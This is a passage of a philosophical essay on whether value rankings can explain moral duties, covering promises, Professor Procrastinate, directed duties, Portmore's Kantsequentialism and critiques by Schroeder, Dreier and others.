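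As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, however, the good that breaking a promise produces must already take account of any badness in breaking it. For Ross's case, the totals have to be equal after that subtraction. Suppose that helping Dora would do 12 units of good:

- Keep the promise and help Ben: 10
- Break it and help Dora: 12 − 2 = 10

The expected ought gives Ann no duty either way, but on the common view she must still keep her promise. Increasing the penalty for a breach does not solve the problem, because if a breach has a value of −d, the totals are equal again when helping Dora would do 10 + d units of good.

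A ranking relative to Ann can give the right verdict because it need not measure overall good. If her ranking subtracts a further 1 for breaking her own promise, keeping it is worth 10 and breaking it 9. She then has a duty to help Ben even though both acts produce equal good. The two acts tie in her ranking if helping Dora would do 13 units. This is not a counterexample to Ross's view, because breaking the promise would then produce more good overall. Consequentializers can therefore match Ross's verdict only by distinguishing what Ann ought to maximise from the good her act produces.

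### Professor Procrastinate

Some people make promises that they could keep but will not. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, because he is the best person for the job. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing will prevent him from doing so. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

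Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. The formula for Q assumes that he will make the best later choice, so accepting has a Q of 10 and he ought to accept. If we instead treat his later choice as a chance event, with a probability of 0.1 that he writes the review, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and he ought to decline. On this second approach, he ought to accept only if the probability that he will write it is above 0.6.

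| How his duty is derived | When the editor asks | Once he has accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No duty either way | Write |
| Expected value, one choice at a time | Accept | Write |
| Expected value of whole policies | Accept and later write | Write |
| Expected value with a predicted later choice | Decline | Write |

The second and third rows differ because accepting does not guarantee that he will write. The strategic duties of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas close this gap.

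Jackson and Pargetter thought that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write. A single ought operator in these stit logics cannot express both, because a duty to accept and write implies a duty to accept, and nobody can have both a duty to accept and a duty not to. A logician who agrees with Jackson and Pargetter would need two operators, one for the best policy open to Procrastinate and another for his best choice given what he will actually do.

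Both approaches have a problem. If his duty depends on the prediction, his own laziness excuses him from accepting a job that he could do well. If it depends on the best he could do, he ought to make a promise that he will break, and the editor will have no review. The second problem is especially awkward for promises, because Expected Act Utilitarianism then cannot treat foreseeable weakness of will as a reason not to promise, even though making a promise one expects to break seems unfair to the person who will rely on it.

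The prediction should affect only whether he accepts. Once he has accepted, writing is a choice again, and writing is worth 10 while not writing is worth 0. He owes the editor a review, however unlikely he is to write it.

### After a breach

If Ann breaks her promise to help Ben on Saturday, she still owes him something, such as an apology or the cost of hiring a mover. As with the missed visit to her aunt, graded values can represent both the duty to keep the promise and the duty to make amends. Keeping the promise has a value of 5, breaking it and making amends 4, and breaking it without amends 3.

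If making amends brought the total back to 5, Ann would have no duty to help on Saturday, because she could break her promise and pay for the mover without any loss of value. Her promise would then amount to an offer to help or pay. Some agreements work like this, but most promises do not, and someone who is fully compensated for a broken promise may still have a complaint.

Markovich makes the consequences of a breach part of what a legal duty is. On this account, x owes y a duty if and only if, necessarily, whenever x fails to fulfil it, y has a claim against the courts that they make x compensate y. The court cannot enforce the original duty, because the time for fulfilling it has passed. Paying a debt late is a different act from paying it by the deadline, even when the debtor has to pay the same sum.

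The account uses one claim to explain another, which threatens an infinite regress. If a court fails to order compensation, y would need a further claim against a higher court. Markovich allows a chain of appeals that ends with the highest court. The account also covers only law. If Ann breaks a promise to have lunch with Ben, he has no claim against any court, but she has still wronged him. A version for morality would have to replace the courts with something else, such as Ben's standing to demand an apology.

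It is harder to say when someone has breached a promise that has no deadline. Rong and Ding represent such a promise by a formula meaning that at some future moment the promisor will have a duty to do what she promised. If Ann promises Ben that she will return his book some day, she may wait until that moment. But the formula does not specify the moment, so it does not show how long she can keep the book before she wrongs him. Ben could settle this by asking for the book back, which would be another exercise of power.

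### Two promises for the same hour

Ann has promised to meet Ben in one town at noon and Dora in another at the same time. If each broken promise has a value of −1, meeting one of them is worth −1 and meeting neither is worth −2. Under both value-based oughts, she has a duty to meet one or the other, but no duty to meet either one in particular.

Directed duties can represent the conflict. Suppose we use one value function for Ann's duties to Ben and another for her duties to Dora, each counting only the promises made to that person. Ann ought to meet Ben under the first function and Dora under the second. She can fulfil either duty, so each still satisfies the principle that "ought" implies "can". Agglomeration holds within her duties to each person, but not across them. The original function still gives her overall duty, which is to meet at least one of them.

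Separating duties by person does not cover conflicts between duties owed to the same person. Ann might have promised Ben both to meet him at noon and to collect his daughter from another town at noon. The function for Ben would then give her only a duty to do one or the other. Representing both promises as binding would require a separate function for each.

Suppose Ann meets Ben instead of Dora. She now owes Dora at least an explanation. A single value function can produce this duty by ranking histories in which she explains above those in which she doesn't. But with that function alone, she must answer for missing a meeting that she had no duty to attend. Under Markovich's definition, if Dora would necessarily have a claim to compensation whenever Ann failed to appear, then Ann owed her a duty to appear. Two conflicting contracts can therefore both bind, and a person who fulfils one may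 have to pay damages for breaching the other.

Before noon, Ann can ask Dora to release her. If there is a 0.3 chance that Dora will agree, asking and then meeting Ben has an expected value of 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, compared with −1 for meeting Ben without asking. Ann therefore ought to ask, unless asking has some drawback of its own. The request makes sense only because Ann still owes Dora the meeting, since Dora would have nothing to release her from if the conflict had cancelled that duty.

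## Whether matching verdicts explains the duty

Suppose that, despite the difficulties with dilemmas, risks and promises, a value function gives the right verdict on everything Ann could do. It ranks the history in which she kills Ben below the one in which Walt kills two people, which gives the correct verdict that she must not kill Ben. The verdicts would be the same whether killing him is wrong because that history ranks lower, or that history ranks lower only because killing him is wrong.

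The fact that two things always go together doesn't show which of them, if either, explains the other. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but this doesn't show that the sides are equal because the angles are. Schuessler gives an example from astronomy. Until the seventeenth century, Ptolemy's earth-centred system yielded the same observable positions for the stars as the sun-centred one, but it lacked the sun-centred system's explanatory power.

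### Bad because wrong, or wrong because bad

E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 raised this problem about promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both thought that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. A consequentialist who explains the wrongness by the badness would then have the explanation backwards. Ross's other argument, about breaking a promise for an equal good, is an objection to a verdict, so a consequentializer can answer it by adjusting a ranking. Adjusting the ranking does not answer the objection about explanation, which applies even if all the verdicts are correct.

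Suppose Ann promised to water Ben's garden but stays at home, and rain waters it before Ben notices. If anything bad has happened, it seems to be that she didn't do what she owed him. If Ben had released her from the promise, she could have stayed at home and nothing bad would have happened. A consequentialist can reply that the badness depends on the promise, and that people can tell whether Ben released her without first deciding whether she acted wrongly. But it is hard to say why an unkept promise should be bad here, except that Ann had a duty to keep it.

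Portmore thinks it is his opponents who have the explanation backwards. He holds that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer what the act would achieve, so Abe must keep his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Portmore supports this view with the idea that every intentional act has some end, and with an argument from simplicity. Someone who breaks a small promise to save a life does the right thing but should still feel some regret. Portmore thinks this makes sense only if keeping promises is one of the ends she ought to have. Believers in side constraints also need ends to explain why a person who could save a life without violating any constraint ought to save it. If everyone must accept that people ought to have certain ends and pursue them, and these two claims already yield all the right verdicts, a separate constraint is unnecessary.

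Portmore adds a case in which a constraint might give no verdict. At a party, Lupe said she would vote for a certain candidate, but she may have been too drunk for her words to count as a promise. Portmore thinks there may be no fact about whether she promised. If so, there is no fact about whether voting for someone else would violate a constraint against breaking promises. But if one of her ends should be that she has definitely broken no promise, she can weigh that end against the good of electing a better candidate.

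These arguments give a reason to include ends in a moral theory, but they don't show that ends are more basic than duties. A believer in side constraints can agree that Abe should care about keeping his promise, but hold that he should care because he must keep it. The regret fits that view equally well, since a person can regret letting down someone she owed something to. Simplicity counts for Portmore's theory only if its explanation is otherwise as good, which Carritt and Ross deny.

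### What "good relative to Ann" could mean

A ranking can explain duties only if people understand it before they know which acts are right. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, doubts that consequentializers have such a ranking. Many of them hold that each agent ought to bring about whatever is best "relative to" that agent. He compares this with a theory that nobody finds attractive, on which each agent ought to bring about whatever is most orange relative to that agent. If "good relative to Ann" just names whatever ranking yields the right verdicts, the two theories are the same, and the first seems more appealing only because it contains the word "good".

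Scientists do use terms that get their meaning from a theory. Physicists posited electrons, for example, and the theory's success is the reason to believe in them. But ordinary consequentialism has the advantage that people can check its assumptions independently of its success as a theory of duty, since most people think that pain is bad before they consider any theory of right action. If "worse relative to Ann" has no meaning outside the theory, nobody can check in the same way whether killing Ben is worse relative to her.

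What is better relative to Ann need not be "better for Ann" in the ordinary sense. *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* suggests "good from Ann's point of view" instead, but adds that we still need an account of what such goodness is. Mark Schroeder finds only one reading of "point of view" that helps, on which something is true from Ann's point of view if she takes it, or ought to take it, to be true. But one killing is better than two. If two killings are better from Ann's point of view, her point of view is mistaken, and so is that of everyone else under a constraint, which means the theory would explain constraints by a universal error about value.

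Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that everyone has and relative reasons, which only some people have, does not supply the missing idea either. On its own, the distinction has nothing to do with constraints, since everyone could have the same reason not to murder. Mark Schroeder argues that Nagel connected the two by assuming that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs, and then positing relative values to match the relative reasons. Anyone who uses those values to support consequentializing therefore relies on an assumption that already favours it.

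The most promising reply is that an outcome is better relative to Ann if she ought to prefer it. Some philosophers similarly understand goodness in general as what people ought to desire. Mark Schroeder (2008), in *Value and the Right Kind of Reason*, points out that such accounts appeal to philosophers with very different commitments, including T. M. Scanlon, who uses one to argue against value-based theories. Portmore's ranking doesn't need the word "good". Appealing to what people ought to prefer answers the comparison with "orange", as it did Regan's similar complaint, because people already have views about what to prefer.

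But the reply also changes the idea that made consequentialism attractive, that it can never be wrong to do what is best. Mark Schroeder compares reinterpreting "best" to letting an atheist accept "God exists" by taking "God" to refer to his wristwatch. Portmore must instead defend the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about what one ought to prefer. Utilitarians and egoists can both accept this idea, since they disagree only about what people ought to prefer. Whether the idea can explain Ann's duty depends on why she ought to prefer two killings by Walt to one of her own.

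### Whose standing matters

Emet thinks there is no good answer. He assumes that the better an outcome is, the more it deserves to be favoured. For Ann's ranking to produce a constraint, her killing Ben must deserve more disfavour from her than Walt's killing two people, and perhaps more than his killing fifty. Emet finds this self-centred. He compares it to a case in which you could help a stranger, but Jane would help him slightly more. If you insisted on helping him yourself because you thought your own good deeds counted for more, you would be seeking glory. A consequentializer therefore has to explain why your own wrongs deserve special weight when your own good deeds do not.

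Emet accepts that a parent has a special reason to prefer that her own child flourish, because being a parent includes a special concern for the child's welfare. Constraints have a different basis. Suppose you foresee that Jane will break both legs on a trip, and you can keep her at home only by breaking one of them now. You may not do this against her will, even though she would be better off. Your reason is her claim that you not treat her that way, and concern for her welfare, however great, would not produce that claim.

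Christopher Howard (not the Howard who defended de se consequentialism) makes a similar charge. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. According to Portmore and the Stanford Encyclopedia, Howard thinks consequentializers must explain your duty to refuse by a "self-indulgent" preference for keeping your own hands clean. Howard thinks the true explanation is that the sixth person has a value that makes it wrong to use them as a mere means. Portmore could answer Mack by denying that his ranking is about the agent's welfare, but he can't answer Howard that way, because a preference can be about your own record without being about your welfare.

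People who reject constraints often accuse someone who refuses to kill one person to save five of caring too much about their own purity. Emet answers that people's claims concern how others act towards them and not, or not directly, what others favour. Ben has a claim that Ann not kill him, but no claim about which outcome she hopes for. She can therefore hope that only one person dies and still have a duty not to kill Ben to bring that about, and this duty does not depend on any preference about her own conduct.

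### Portmore's answer

Portmore replies that a consequentialist can also begin with the victim. He combines his ranking with a Kantian account of the value of persons and calls the result Kantsequentialism. It explains Ann's duty in five steps:

1. Ben is a person, and persons have a kind of value that calls for respect.
2. Ann therefore has a duty to respect him, where respect is an attitude and not an act.
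3. Because she must respect him, she must make it one of her ends not to treat him as a mere means.
4. This end generally has priority over her others, so she ought to prefer sparing Ben to killing him as a means of stopping Walt.
5. She therefore must not kill him.

Howard inferred that because the reason to spare someone comes from that person's value, it does not come from a preference about outcomes. Portmore points out that this doesn't follow, because the reason could come from a preference about outcomes that itself comes from the person's value.

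Portmore also denies that the preference in the fourth step is about clean hands. Suppose you have given Valentino two doses of poison, while Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. One dose is fatal. You then get two doses of antidote, each of which counteracts one dose of poison. You could give both to Valentino and avoid becoming a murderer, or give one each to Vladimir and Vasily and save two people instead of one. Someone who cared most about clean hands would save Valentino, but Portmore's theory can require you to save the other two, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and can't change that now. The same reasoning gives the right answer if Ann planted a bomb yesterday and can disable it only by killing Ben.

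Portmore has a good answer to the charge of self-indulgence, but it concedes much of what Carritt and Ross wanted. His theory explains the duty not to kill Ben by a ranking, and explains the ranking by a prior duty to respect him. In a footnote, he allows that there is no straightforward answer to whether the right or the good comes first. He also accepts that his theory isn't consequentialist if consequentialism requires the ranking to be the foundation of everything else.

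He still distinguishes what ultimately explains a duty from the feature that makes an act wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a theologian who believes that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills whatever produces the most happiness. Happiness is the ultimate rationale, but God's will makes the acts right. If the theologian came to believe that God willed torture, he would have to conclude that torture was right. By the same test, what an agent ought to prefer determines whether an act is wrong in Portmore's theory. If enough lives are at stake, Ann ought to prefer the outcome in which she kills Ben, and she may then kill him even though she still owes him respect.

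It is less clear that the preference is needed. It mainly lets Ann weigh respect for Ben against her other ends. But Ross weighed conflicting duties without first ranking outcomes. And when Portmore contrasts his approach with side constraints, he allows readers to replace "ends" with "reasons" because he sees no real difference. Respect, as Portmore describes it, already includes a disposition not to treat people as mere means. If Ann respects Ben, she is disposed not to kill him whether or not she has a view about which outcome to prefer. The ranking is essential only for someone who already accepts that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer. Paul Hurley and others reject that premise, and the Kantian account of persons does not support it.

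Portmore appeals to more than the victim's standing. In one example, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move, but can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to the other two. Portmore thinks Joe should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two, but should not break it merely so that David can keep his own promises to Bill and Frank. Mark's standing is the same in both cases, so Portmore explains the difference by Joe's special responsibility for his own promises, an explanation he calls agent-focused.

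Directed duties suggest an explanation that focuses on the people who received the promises. In the first case, Mark, Bill and Frank all have claims against Joe, and he can satisfy either one claim or two. In the second, only Mark has a claim against Joe, while Bill and Frank have claims against David. Joe can see this difference without giving extra weight to his own record.

### One theory or two

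Dreier holds that a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, like a boiling point given as 100 degrees Celsius or as 212 degrees Fahrenheit. "Killing Ben is wrong because its outcome ranks lower" and "its outcome ranks lower because killing him is wrong" would then describe the same fact, so there may be nothing left to argue about. For Dreier, the important question is which features of the situation affect the verdict, and these can be the same in both theories.

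Schuessler reports that Dreier revised this view in response to an objection from Portmore. Dreier now requires the rewritten theory to have counterparts to the original theory's justifications as well as its verdicts. This makes the equivalence harder to establish. For instance, a version that gives the agent's own lies extra disvalue leaves out a justification like Schuessler's, which appeals to what people are accountable for.

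Dreier's view depends on the idea that a good outcome is simply one worth choosing. S. Andrew Schroeder replies that many non-consequentialists have a reason to separate being good from being worth choosing. Nozick considered a theory on which people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never use human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can outweigh another's loss, whereas the constraint only divides acts into permitted and forbidden. Someone who accepts this theory can therefore reasonably use "good" only for happiness and treat happiness as one of two things that make an act worth choosing. Dreier gives no argument that they must use the word more broadly, and he describes his own idea as a hunch.

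Theories can also agree completely about which outcomes are better and still disagree about duties. Frank Jackson imagines someone who can raise both arms, one arm or neither. The results will be wonderful if she raises both, dreadful if she raises only her left, and acceptable otherwise. She could raise both, but if she raises her left arm she will leave the right one down. Possibilists think she ought to raise her left arm, and actualists think she ought not to. Horty's logic gives the possibilists' answer, because raising both arms is the only optimal choice and it guarantees that her left arm goes up. The ranking alone does not settle her duty, because the logic also needs a rule for deriving duties from rankings.

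If theories with matching verdicts can still differ, rewriting one as the other may lose an explanation. S. Andrew Schroeder gives the example of a contractualist, who thinks acts are right because of what people could agree to. She might be attracted to the idea that agents may always do what is best, but find her own explanation more attractive. Frances Kamm's theory would also lose its explanation. She bases constraints on people's inviolability, a moral status that nobody's actions can give or take away. Ann can affect whether someone violates Ben, but not whether he is inviolable. A ranking can count each violation as bad, but that is not the same as recognising his status.

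S. Andrew Schroeder concludes that consequentializers have given committed opponents no compelling reason to rewrite their theories. Portmore's case rests largely on intuition. Dreier also needs a practical reason to prefer the consequentialist form, because if the two forms are equivalent, consequentialists could equally well rewrite their own theories as non-consequentialist ones. The remaining reason to use rankings is pragmatic, and it isn't meant to explain duties.

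### Kantianizing utilitarianism

Consequentialists can rewrite Kant's theory, and Kantians can likewise rewrite utilitarianism by equating respect for humanity with maximising happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia generalises the method to any two rival theories, one on which feature F makes acts right and one on which feature G does. A supporter of the first theory can match all the rival's verdicts by assuming that acts have F exactly when they have G, if this is possible. For example, someone who thinks that God's will makes acts right can adopt Kant's verdicts by assuming that God wills respect for humanity.

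If matching verdicts were enough to show that value explains Ann's duty to spare Ben, other matching verdicts would show that respect explains the duties utilitarians accept and that God's will explains the duties Kantians accept. The same duty would then have several competing ultimate explanations. Matching verdicts cannot support one over the others, so a consequentialist needs some other argument for treating value as the ultimate explanation.

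Benjamin Sachs adds that non-consequentialists can use the same ranking of outcomes. Once a consequentializer has shown that Ann ought to prefer the outcome in which she spares Ben, Kantians can accept this and agree that it is never wrong to bring about what one ought to prefer, while still explaining her duty by respect. Consequentialists can keep this advantage for themselves only if the attractive idea includes the claim that preferences explain duties. But Carritt and Ross reject that claim, and it is less obviously attractive than the idea that people may do what they ought to prefer.

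### What a truth condition commits a logician to

The definitions of "ought" in Horty's logic and in Expected Act Utilitarianism give truth conditions for sentences such as "Ann ought to see to it that A". A logician can accept these conditions without claiming that Ann has the duty because of the values. Since Horty left open what the values measure, his definition allows either that the values explain the duties or that the duties explain the values.

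The delivery drone illustrates both cases. Its rewards explain why it is obliged, in the logic's sense, to take the shortest route. But any hidden value that made it optimal to avoid the playground would have to come from the norm the designers added, which is the circularity Makarova and Abbas acknowledge. The truth condition would be the same in both cases, but in the second the norm would explain the value, not the other way round.

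Decision theorists face a similar choice about utility. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, including transitivity and Independence, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected value is higher. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Some philosophers think the numbers measure something real, such as how strongly she desires each outcome, while others think they only summarise her preferences. On the second view, tea has a higher utility than coffee because she prefers it, so the utility doesn't explain her preference.

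The same method can turn moral verdicts into values. Suppose a theory permits Ann to impose a risk of death on someone to cure a headache, but only if the risk is no higher than 1 in 1,001. Let curing the headache be worth 1 and doing nothing be worth 0. At the limit, acting and doing nothing must have the same expected value, so if a death is worth −w,

(1,000/1,001) × 1 + (1/1,001) × (−w) = 0

and w is 1,000. This number may help to calculate verdicts about other risks, but it can't explain why the limit is 1 in 1,001, because the limit is where the number came from.

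We still learn something about the person's preferences from the theorem, because preferences that break the conditions have no such numbers. Similarly, duties that fit a value function follow certain principles, such as agglomeration. This is a fact about the pattern of the duties, which Kantians and utilitarians can both accept.

Values can explain duties only if people have evidence for the values that does not come from the duties. The case of the ten trapped miners meets this condition. People can count how many miners each choice would save, and judge that more survivors are better, before deciding what the rescuer ought to do. But if Ann's killing Ben counts as 1,000 times worse than a killing by Walt, and the only evidence for this is that she must not kill Ben, the number is just another way of stating the duty and does not explain it.

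Treating the values as a mere record avoids the dispute about explanation, but a single ranking can still obscure moral distinctions. S. Andrew Schroeder discusses a deontic logic by Paul McNamara that orders possible worlds by how morally acceptable they are. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many non-consequentialists would say this is wrong but has a better result than some permissible alternatives. In a single order, the act can rank no higher than just below the lowest-ranked permissible act. Giving slightly too little to charity might rank in the same place, although it is wrong for a different reason and does not have a better result. Using separate orders for goodness and constraints could distinguish the two acts.
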